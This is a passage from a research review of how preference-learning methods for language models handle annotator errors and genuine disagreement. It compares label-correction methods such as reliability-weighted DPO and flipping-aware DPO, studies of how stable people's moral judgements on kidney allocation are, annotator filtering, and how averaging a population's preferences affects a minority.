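Suppose the feature model gives patient A a 0.6 chance of being the better choice. One annotator with a flip rate of 0.05 chooses A, and two with flip rates of 0.3 choose B. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.051 for A and 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.010 for B, so A is the true preference with probability 0.84, even though the majority chose B. In the next step, this pair counts as 0.84 of an error for each annotator who chose B and 0.16 of an error for the one who chose A.

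Gupta and Narayanan tested the method on comparisons of wines with known quality scores, using six simulated annotators. It recovered their flip rates fairly well:

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flip rate (%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Estimated flip rate (%) | 3.2 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 24.6 | 27.3 |

On the red wines, it inferred the true preference for 97.9% of pairs, compared with 95.9% for a majority vote. The advantage disappeared when there were only three annotators and shrank as all the annotators became noisier. Fitting a separate model to each annotator and adding up the scores was right only 55.2% of the time because the separate models were poor, which Gupta and Narayanan attribute to the type of model they chose.

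They also sorted the pairs into clusters by the difference between the options' features and estimated a separate flip rate for each annotator in each cluster. This made no real difference on the wines, where the simulated error rates didn't depend on the pair. In a second test, five simple classifiers acted as annotators and compared handwritten digits, so the errors were natural rather than simulated. Accuracy was 78.0% with a majority vote, 78.1% with one flip rate per annotator, and 79.7% with varying rates.

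*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) gives every item its own difficulty, as in the theory of school tests. In its simplest model, the chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty. An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, and half the time on an item of difficulty 2. The methods were tested on classification tasks, not comparisons. On six datasets with known answers, estimates of ability and difficulty made without the answers mostly agreed closely with estimates made with them. But when the researchers trained classifiers on the raw labels, no method significantly improved both accuracy (measured by F1) and the calibration of the probabilities.

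All of these models assume one true answer per item, so they count an annotator's sincere minority views as errors.

### Estimating the reliability of each label

A flip rate measures how often an annotator's labels are wrong, but it doesn't identify the wrong ones. In the example where 75% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are wrong, 30 labels in every 100 are for B, and 7.5 of those are flips. A label for B is three times as likely to be a sincere minority answer as a mistake. If 99% of people preferred A and 10% of labels were still wrong, about 92% of the labels for B would be mistakes.

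Latent collective preference optimisation, the method of Cao and colleagues, repeats this calculation throughout training. If the language model currently gives the recorded answer a probability of p, and the annotator's estimated reliability is r, the probability that the label is correct is

c = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

The model then trains on c times the loss on the recorded label plus 1 − c times the loss on the reversed label. After each batch, the reliability moves a tenth of the way towards the average value of c. With a reliability of 0.9, the starting value, the formula gives:

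| Model's probability for the recorded answer | Estimated chance that the label is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |

This is expectation-maximisation again, and each training step has the same gradient as the noise-aware loss with e = 1 − r. The method can estimate each annotator's reliability, but the data for the main experiments did not identify the annotators. Cao and colleagues therefore treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator, which amounts to learning a single flip rate.

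These experiments used prompts from UltraFeedback, a large collection of AI-rated chatbot responses, with no added noise. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges responses, the method raised DPO's win rate (adjusted for response length) from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama model. It also improved three other training methods. But the gain depended on the settings. For the Mistral model, a starting reliability of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave win rates of about 31%. The main results use the setting that did best on this measure, so the seven-point gain may be overstated.

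Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true value if the model's preference probabilities are already exactly right. This is a demanding assumption, because a developer with such a model would have little need to clean the labels. In a separate test with injected noise, the estimates closely tracked the true values.

Luo and colleagues instead give every comparison its own weight w, from 1 (use the label as it is) through 0.5 (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). The weight takes the place of 1 − e in the noise-aware loss. Without a further restriction, the model could explain away any label it did not fit, so a penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1. Their method, reliability-weighted DPO, works as follows:

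1. Train with ordinary DPO first, so that the model has some idea of the preferences.
2. For each comparison, measure how strongly the model agrees with the label, in units of the typical spread of agreement across the dataset.
3. Keep the weight at 1 if the model agrees or disagrees only mildly. Otherwise lower it, the more so the stronger the disagreement.
4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

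With the settings used for the language model, a comparison that the model contradicts by one unit gets a weight of 0.91 on the first pass, and one that it contradicts by three units gets 0.60. The weights stay above one half with these settings, so the method reduces the influence of suspicious labels without reversing any, though other settings allow a full reversal.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for ties, where neither response is better. It splits each comparison between three states (correct, flipped and tied), based on how the model's agreement with the label compares with the running average. It then mixes the losses for the three states, with the loss for ties discouraging a strong preference in either direction. Training starts with ordinary DPO and gradually introduces the corrections. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won an average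 of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%.

Luo and colleagues compared these methods on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. The table shows how often each trained model beat one trained by DPO on the original labels, as judged by a reward model:

| Method | No flips (%) | 10% flipped (%) | 20% flipped (%) | 30% flipped (%) |
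|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Corrected loss | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The researchers gave both label smoothing and the corrected loss the true flip rate. Even so, label smoothing did worse than no correction, and the corrected loss undid only part of the damage from flipped labels. The two methods that adjust individual comparisons performed well at every noise level.

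The details suggest that neither PLC-DPO nor reliability-weighted DPO reliably found the wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were flipped, 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, which is what random corrections would achieve. Reliability-weighted DPO did better, with 43% of its correction on flipped pairs, but it detected only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so much of the benefit may come from gentler training in general. Both also became slightly less accurate at predicting the original labels. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that users like better, but a model of ethical preferences has to predict people's judgements.

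There is also a limit on how accurately any method can detect flipped labels. Luo and colleagues show that when half of all labels are flipped, even if we know the true preference shares exactly, the best possible guess about whether a given label is flipped is wrong as often as people sincerely give the less popular answer. If people split 75 to 25, that is 25% of the time. Identifying every flip in a dataset of 20,000 comparisons with one label each would require people to split by roughly 20,000 to one or more on every pair, but researchers study ethical dilemmas largely because people's answers are more evenly divided.

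In simulations with known weights and randomly flipped labels, reliability-weighted DPO mainly corrected the size of the estimated weights. We would expect this if random flips shrink utility gaps without reordering the options. The overall error in the weights fell from 0.632 to 0.381, but the error in their direction, which alone determines the ranking, barely changed, from 0.383 to 0.378. Training on the true labels gave a direction error of 0.150.

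### When errors depend on the question

People probably make more mistakes on some questions than on others. For example, if annotators tire of reading long responses, they will make more errors on pairs with long responses. These errors do more than shrink the gaps, and collecting more labels won't remove them.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the noise-aware loss with a different flip rate for each comparison. In their method, flipping-aware DPO, a logistic regression predicts the flip rate from three kinds of features:

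- the length of the responses,
- how predictable their text is to the language model,
- how strongly the model prefers one to the other.

After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model. A label with a predicted flip rate above one half counts in favour of the other response.

The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback and on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels and measured accuracy on clean test labels. These are the results for a small model with one billion parameters:

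| Data | Labels flipped (%) | DPO (%) | Label smoothing (%) | Corrected loss (%) | Flipping-aware DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 40 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| HH Golden | 0 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| HH Golden | 20 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| HH Golden | 40 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

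This method's gains are by far the largest of any here, but the test favoured it. The researchers chose which labels to flip using a logistic regression of the same form as the one their method fits, and flipped every label whose score exceeded a threshold. This reversed whole classes of comparisons together, so a method that recognised such a class could correct it. To make the task harder, they let their method use only the length features, but these evidently contained most of the information. On UltraFeedback, the method was even more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%.

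The results without added flips are a better guide to natural noise. On UltraFeedback, accuracy was about five points higher than with DPO, but an AI judge still preferred 67% of the responses to the untrained model's.

For ethical comparisons, reversing a whole class of answers would be risky. If people often contradicted the model on dilemmas with many characters, the regression might treat their answers as mistakes and reverse them. But the model might instead be wrong about how people weigh large groups. Luo and colleagues' simulations also give reason for caution, because even the best method had an overall error of 0.526 when flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, compared with 0.167 for training on the true labels.

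### Tests on value-laden data

The published tests of these correction methods cover wines, digits, film reviews and general chatbot responses, but not ethical dilemmas. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Chowdhury and colleagues used it for some of their experiments with added noise, and report that their corrected loss performed better than ordinary DPO and label smoothing.

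Harmlessness labels involve values, but many of the pairs are easy. Ordinary DPO reaches 98.9% accuracy on HH Golden, which suggests that the preferred responses are recognisably different from the rejected ones, as Xu and colleagues also point out. Hardly any model could predict answers to the kidney or driving dilemmas as accurately.

Results on these prompts are also less consistent than on general ones. Cho and colleagues compared their method with DPO using three language models, all trained on UltraFeedback without added flips:

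| Model | Wins on UltraFeedback prompts (%) | Wins on helpful-harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 52.5 | 45.8 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 56.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 58.8 | 65.4 |

The largest model gained most on the helpful-harmless prompts, while the smallest did worse than with ordinary DPO.

### Test questions with known answers

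Researchers can also prevent or at least measure errors while they collect the labels. They commonly mix in test questions with known answers. Nobody should sincerely get these wrong, so an annotator's failure rate on them estimates their flip rate, which a developer can use in the corrected loss. The estimate is rough. For an annotator with a 10% flip rate, its standard deviation is about seven percentage points with 20 test questions and three with 100.

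Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that good test questions need near-certain answers and should look like the other questions. They choose the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts check them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

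They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Some test questions were realistic comparisons chosen in this way, and others contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. Annotators who got all the realistic test questions right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed any. The gap was smaller for the questions with instructions, which are easy to spot.

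Paying a bonus for passing the test gives annotators a reason to be careful, but those who want to save effort will do just enough to pass. The result therefore remains uncertain even in a long test, whereas a few more questions would soon make it almost certain if effort were fixed. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. Ibrahim and colleagues add that quality control during collection becomes harder and less cost-effective as datasets grow, which is one reason for correcting labels afterwards.

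Test questions are better at catching random clicking than hesitation. Liu and colleagues also describe annotators whose lack of effort has the same effect as shrinking every utility gap. On a pair with a gap of 4, an annotator who halves the gap still gives the expected answer 88% of the time, compared with 98% for a fully committed annotator. On a pair with a gap of 8, the two are almost indistinguishable. Obvious questions, which make the best tests, are therefore poor at detecting this kind of noise.

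Ethical surveys can also include such questions. Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, for example, included a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone. Letting a reward model pick the questions is riskier in ethics, because the model may be highly confident about some questions on which a small minority sincerely disagrees. A test built on those questions would exclude that minority along with careless respondents.

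## When is a conflicting label an error, and when is it a real difference of view?

A label is an error if the person who gave it would change it after reconsidering, and a real difference of view if they would stand by it. One answer per person isn't enough to tell which. If 100 people each compare patients A and B once and 70 choose A, the other 30 may have made a mistake or may sincerely prefer B. Asking more people once each wouldn't help, because the pooled labels would look the same in both cases.

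Mixtures of error and real disagreement also fit these labels. As the assumed rate of random flips, e, rises from 0 to 0.3, the correction for those flips raises the estimated true share from 70% to 100%. Developers who want to use this correction therefore need some other way to find e.

One way to tell errors from real differences of view is to ask everyone the same question again. If each answer has an independent probability e of being a slip, a person's two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), regardless of what share of people prefer option A.

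| Explanation | Labels for A (%) | People who change their answer when asked again (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, 30% of answers are slips | 70 | 42 |
| 70% prefer A, no slips | 70 | 0 |
| 75% prefer A, 10% of answers are slips | 70 | 18 |
| Everyone is torn and picks A seven times in ten | 70 | 42 |

If 18% of people change their answers when asked again, we can infer that the error rate e is 0.1 and that 75% really prefer A. But people who are torn change their answers just as often as people who slip. Asking again also doesn't reveal mistakes that a person makes every time, such as reading the obesity scale backwards.

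Few researchers ask the same annotator the same question more than once. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported whether annotators agreed with themselves over time.

### Identities, response times and reasons

If the data record who gave each label, a person's answers to different questions can partly replace repeated answers to the same one. Suppose two pairs both set dependents against life-years, and 30% of the answers to each favour life-years. If those answers are random slips, 9% of people will favour life-years on both pairs. If 30% of people sincerely favour life-years, 30% will do so on both. If 60% of people click at random and the rest favour dependents, 15% will. The random clickers would also get half of the obvious questions wrong, which sincere dissenters would not.

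Published datasets often lack this information. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used only two collections of chatbot comparisons because very few public ones have several labels per item, and only one of the two identified the annotators. Pooled labels on several related pairs can still rule out some explanations. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) shows which patterns could arise because some comparisons are harder than others, which could arise from differences between people, and which require both.

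Response times also help, because close calls usually take longer. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that noisy choices can't reveal preferences without assumptions about the noise, but that response times can make those assumptions unnecessary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard psychological model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches +½ (choose A) or −½ (choose B). If the evidence drifts towards A at a rate d equal to the utility gap, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact chance of choosing A, and the average response time is tanh(d/2) / (2d).

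Response time separates two groups that produce nearly the same labels. If 100 people all lean slightly towards A (d = 0.85), they split 70 to 30 and take 0.24 units of time on average. If 70 people firmly support A and 30 firmly support B (d = 4 and −4), they split about 69 to 31 and take 0.12 units, half as long. Quick answers can also come from carelessness, but people with firm views would give the same quick answer if asked again.

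*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of chatbot responses. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses at least twice. This switching suggests indecision more than haste.

Annotators can also explain their answers. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), they judged how two sentences were logically related and wrote an explanation for each label. In a second round, they reviewed the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if each annotator who had chosen it rejected their own explanations for it. This comes close to asking people whether they stand by their answers, although someone who rejects an earlier explanation may have changed their mind.

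In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators of social media posts gave a simpler kind of reason by highlighting the words that led them to call a post hateful or merely offensive. In 58% of the cases where two annotators chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either were highlighted by both. In these cases, the two had evidently read the post in much the same way, so inattentive reading is unlikely to explain the disagreement. They may still have disagreed about what "hateful" means rather than about how bad the post was.

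### Asking the same people up to twenty times

The best evidence on ethical comparisons comes from two small studies of kidney allocation in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Each study had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered, and in Study Two they appeared twice per session. The researchers analysed the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who answered at least 300 questions.

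They measured consistency as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice, so the lowest possible value is 50%. On the three easy pairs in each study, consistency was at least 99%. These are the results for the three controversial pairs in Study Two:

| Pair | Overall split (%) | Average consistency (%) | Average time for usual answer (seconds) | Average time for unusual answer (seconds) |
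|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 to 37 | 85.8 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 53 to 47 | 86.4 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 72 to 28 | 87.9 | 9.1 | 12.4 |

For the second pair, most of the 53 to 47 split came from disagreement between people who usually repeated their own answers. If everyone had chosen at random in that ratio, a typical person's more frequent choice would have made up only about 60% of their 10 to 20 answers. The actual figure was 86%. Treating the remaining 14% as random slips and correcting for them changes the split only to 54 to 46.

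Few of the unusual answers can have been misclicks. In Study Two, people had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over unusual answers, and their answers varied most when their fitted utilities for the two patients were close. The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. People were 99% consistent on one easy pair that differed on five features, the same number as each of the three controversial pairs.

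Developers can't simply drop the close calls, because answers to difficult pairs are the most informative about how someone makes decisions, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. If one patient is better on every feature a person cares about, the answer doesn't show how they trade one feature against another.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. In Study Two, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The gap seems small, but the comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had more data. Even for simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, session models agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely.

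### Four hundred people over three to five sessions

Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They started with 1,410 participants and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions, who may be more careful than most people. Sessions were about two days apart, and six of the pairs appeared twice in each session.

The repeated pairs varied in difficulty. Two had one feature favouring one patient and seven favouring the other, two had two features on each side and the rest equal, and two had four on each side. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and less often on the two pairs with the fewest trade-offs. People who took longer or used more features also answered less consistently. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise.

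They then compared models fitted to different sessions of the same person on 10,000 random pairs. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Dividing people at the median on both measures gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and fewer over time |
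| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Used more features at first, and fewer over time |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with changing weights |

The changing weights in the last group are hard to interpret, because someone with fixed priorities who often makes labeling mistakes would also produce different weights in each session.

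Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model (GPT-2) trained on half of everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, though it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. We would expect some difference because inconsistent people are harder to predict, so the trend over time is more informative. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its error for the most unstable group grew with the number of questions since training, in three cases out of four. A constant rate of slips would raise the error but wouldn't make it grow over time, so either these people's priorities were changing or they were becoming more careless.

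### Slips, simplification and changes of mind

Suppose someone answers the same question eight times. They might choose A four times and then B four times, or they might alternate. A model fitted to all eight answers predicts a 50% chance of A either way. But in the first case, the person may have changed their mind, and if so, the last four answers are the right ones to use.

If a label is a slip, developers should correct it or give it less weight, as the methods in the previous section try to do. It is harder to tell whether simplification is an error. Many people in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case the early answers are better. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by answering, in which case the later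 answers are better. The choices fit both explanations, but asking again after a long rest might help to distinguish them, since people who were only tired should go back to using more features.

When someone changes their mind after reflection, their new labels should replace the old ones. In the 20 interviews behind *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four people, while explaining their reasoning, changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then found while comparing two patients that the hours seemed to indicate quality of life. A model trained equally on this person's old and new answers would give working hours a weight that the person never thought was right.

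Four interviewees said they needed more information. Two others thought that dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young, but the survey didn't give ages. If people assume different details on different days, their answers will change even though their values haven't. The designers should then fix the question rather than the labels.

Stated reasons help to separate errors from real differences of view, but they are not fully reliable. In the study of 404 people, those with the most consistent answers tended to rate more features as influential than their choices suggested.

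### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in the two sets of chatbot comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They examined a sample of disputed pairs from each and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair:

| Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38 | 44 |
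| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The method favours this conclusion because its categories describe differences between the responses, and none covers annotator mistakes. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so it is easy to find a plausible reason for a disagreement afterwards. Most of the causes they identify are also matters of style.

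Studies of more value-laden judgements point in a similar direction. In one case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes disagreement mainly to stable differences between annotators and to pairs of annotators who consistently agree or clash, not to ambiguous items. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that gender and race significantly affect judgements of toxicity and hate speech. But demographic group alone is not enough to predict someone's labels. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation comes from how individuals react to particular items.

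Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels express no preference. In a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, they found 44 cases where someone rated the same chatbot response more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no view to report, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. That answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what comes to mind.

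Researchers separate errors from real differences of view by judging whether the content contains anything to have a view about. A choice between two kidney patients clearly does, so non-attitudes like those about "Hello" should be rarer there, though constructed preferences, which people form only when asked, may be common.

### What filtering removes

Many developers discard annotators who disagree too much with the others. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tests three such filters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the careless annotators, whom the paper calls spammers. One dataset contains judgements of harmful language by 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other is an opinion survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers.

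On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harmful-language data, two of the three filters did slightly better if they removed only a few people, and they did best at 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average label away from the honest annotators' average, because the filters discarded people with unusual opinions.

The filters failed because they are designed to catch random answers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the few spammers whose answers stood out tended to give the same answer every time. If 80% of honest answers are "no", a spammer who always clicks "no" agrees with the others more often than a careful person with unusual views does.

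Filtering can also make a dataset appear to contain less disagreement than the annotators produced. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that restricting the data to a subset raised one measure of agreement between two annotators from 0.38 to 0.49. It warns that the higher figure describes only the remaining items and doesn't correct the original one. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of HelpSteer2 left out high-disagreement samples, so anyone who trained on it saw less conflict than there had been.

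Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering annotators by their consistency with themselves also changes the result, even though it seems safer because it would keep people who consistently disagree with the majority. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers see this as evidence that inconsistent ratings lean towards leniency. Part of the effect may come from the scale, because someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

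### Should disagreement count as noise?

Cao and colleagues, whose correction method assumes a hidden consensus, give a practical argument for treating disagreement as noise. They write that structured disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that has to learn a single preference. A hospital with one kidney must choose one patient, and if it chooses patient A, a label for patient B conflicts with that decision whether the person who gave it sincerely preferred B or made a mistake.

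The equivalence no longer holds when the model has to do more than pick a winner. A method that attributes all 30 dissenting labels to slips will estimate that support for A is unanimous. Sincere disagreement also recurs across questions, whereas independent slips tend to cancel out. For example, labels from people who care most about life-years will shift the model in the same direction on every pair that involves life-years. *A Density Estimation Perspective on Learning from Pairwise Human Preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong assumptions about how annotators behave can lead to poorly adapted models, and suggests that groups with diverse viewpoints could cause this problem.

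Others want to preserve disagreement as information. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority votes discard minority perspectives on subjective questions with no universal answer, and that standard agreement scores give developers an incentive to remove people who differ. The kidney pair that split 53 to 47 supports this view, since most people on both sides were consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should first check whether the labels express preferences. For example, a model could not learn anyone's values from the spread of ratings for "Hello."

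Keswani and colleagues take a position between these two. They think a system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral views and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by fatigue. Most people would probably want this for their own answers. But someone has to decide which changes are legitimate, and a developer could dismiss unwelcome answers as fatigue. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone don't reveal why people's answers change. They suggest asking people for their reasons and, for some participants, pointing out the inconsistencies. Respondents could then decide which answer stands.

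Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to treat conflicting labels depends on why developers collect them. If annotators are there to apply the developers' own standards, a label that departs from those standards is wrong even if it is sincere. If annotators provide evidence about a fact, disagreement means that someone is mistaken, and a majority vote can be reasonable. If they provide evidence about what a community thinks, the spread of answers is the finding. If they have authority to decide as representatives of the public, their answers count because of who they are, just as votes count in an election even if some voters would change their minds a week later.

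Coyne recommends splitting annotation tasks into parts and treating each according to its purpose. For kidney allocation, this could mean averaging doctors' conflicting estimates of the risk of rejection, while reporting the public's conflicting views on dependents as they are.

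## What do minorities and overall welfare lose under each approach?

When a system averages per-person models, a minority usually wins less than its share of disputed decisions. Training on pooled labels can have the same effect. Pooled labels also contain little information about how strongly people feel, so the top-ranked option may be much worse on average than another. The remedies either choose between options at random or require more information about each person.

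### How often a 30% minority gets its way

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how averaging everyone's weight vectors, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed, affects a minority. They assume two groups, with the same weights for everyone in a group, and that every weight vector has length one.

Suppose that only dependents and life-years matter in a kidney decision, and that both are scaled so that large differences are equally common in each. Seventy per cent of people care only about dependents, so their weight vector is (1, 0). The other 30% care only about life-years, so theirs is (0, 1). The average weight vector is (0.7, 0.3).

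The two groups disagree when one patient has more dependents and the other would gain more life-years. The averaged model gives dependents a weight of 0.7 and life-years a weight of 0.3, so it agrees with the minority only if the second patient's lead in life-years is more than about 2.3 times the first patient's lead in dependents.

We can find how often this happens by plotting each disputed pair as a point (x, y). If no direction is more common than another, the points spread evenly over the 90 degrees between the two axes. The minority wins in the 23.2 degrees nearest the life-years axis, so it wins 23.2/90, or 25.8%, of the disputes.

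In general, the minority's share of the disputes is the angle between the majority's vector and the averaged vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. The formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree on (%) | Disputes won by a 10% minority (%) | By a 30% minority (%) | By a 40% minority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17 | 9.7 | 29.6 | 39.8 |
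| 60° | 33 | 8.7 | 28.3 | 39.0 |
| 90° | 50 | 7.0 | 25.8 | 37.4 |
| 120° | 67 | 4.8 | 21.1 | 34.1 |
| 150° | 83 | 2.3 | 12.5 | 25.5 |

A minority that largely agrees with the majority gets almost its full share. That share shrinks as the groups differ more, because opposing weights cancel and leave mostly the majority's view.

The minority would do even worse if people voted on each pair of patients, since the 70% would win every time. The result also depends on all vectors having the same length, which Noothigattu and colleagues did not require. If the minority's vector were twice as long, the average would be (0.7, 0.6) and the minority would win 45% of the disputes. This is how three people could outweigh seven in the earlier kidney example.

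A pooled linear model gives the minority the same 25.8% in this case. If everyone answers without error and the pairs are spread evenly over all directions, the weights that best fit the pooled labels point the same way as the average of the length-one vectors. Unlike averaging, pooling limits how much influence someone can gain by being consistent, because once their answers contain no errors, a longer weight vector wouldn't change any of their labels.

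### When people misreport their preferences

Feffer and colleagues also let each group report any weight vector of length one, true or not. If the majority is honest, the minority does best by reporting about (−0.43, 0.90), as if having dependents counted against a patient. This raises its share of the disputes from 25.8% to 28.2%.

The majority can gain much more by misreporting. If the minority reports (0, 1), the majority can report about (0.90, −0.43), as if gaining life-years counted against a patient. The average is then (0.63, 0), which points in the majority's true direction, so the majority wins every dispute. The majority can achieve this whatever the minority reports.

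The majority therefore wins everything in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its report. A stable outcome exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)),

where α is the minority's share of the population. The limit is 155° for a 30% minority and 125° for a 45% minority. Beyond it, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

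Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this can happen without coordination if people know the size of each group and the direction of the average. But one person among the 1.3 million in the Moral Machine data would have almost no effect, so few would bother to lie. Misreporting is a more realistic worry with a small panel, such as the 23 people who helped design the food-donation system, or with an organised campaign.

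### The same percentages can hide different welfare

Welfare here means an option's average utility across the whole population, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a chatbot, utility could be how useful each person finds a response. In a kidney decision, it can only measure how strongly each person favours an outcome. Not everyone will accept that one strong judgement should outweigh several weak ones, but those who do will want a system that considers how strong each judgement is.

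Comparison labels don't provide enough information for this. Suppose each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, so that

P(A over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B))),

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how reliably people choose the option they prefer. With β = 5, these two populations produce the same labels:

| Population | 19.9% of people | The other 80.1% | Average utility of A | Average utility of B | Labels for A (%) |
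|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 50 |
| Second | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0.1, B = 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 50 |

In the first population, a fifth of the people strongly prefer A and choose it 99% of the time. The rest slightly prefer B and choose it 62% of the time. The labels split evenly, even though A's average utility is two and a half times B's. The second population is the same except that A and B are swapped, so its labels also split evenly. A developer can't tell which population they are dealing with from pooled data on this pair, however much they collect.

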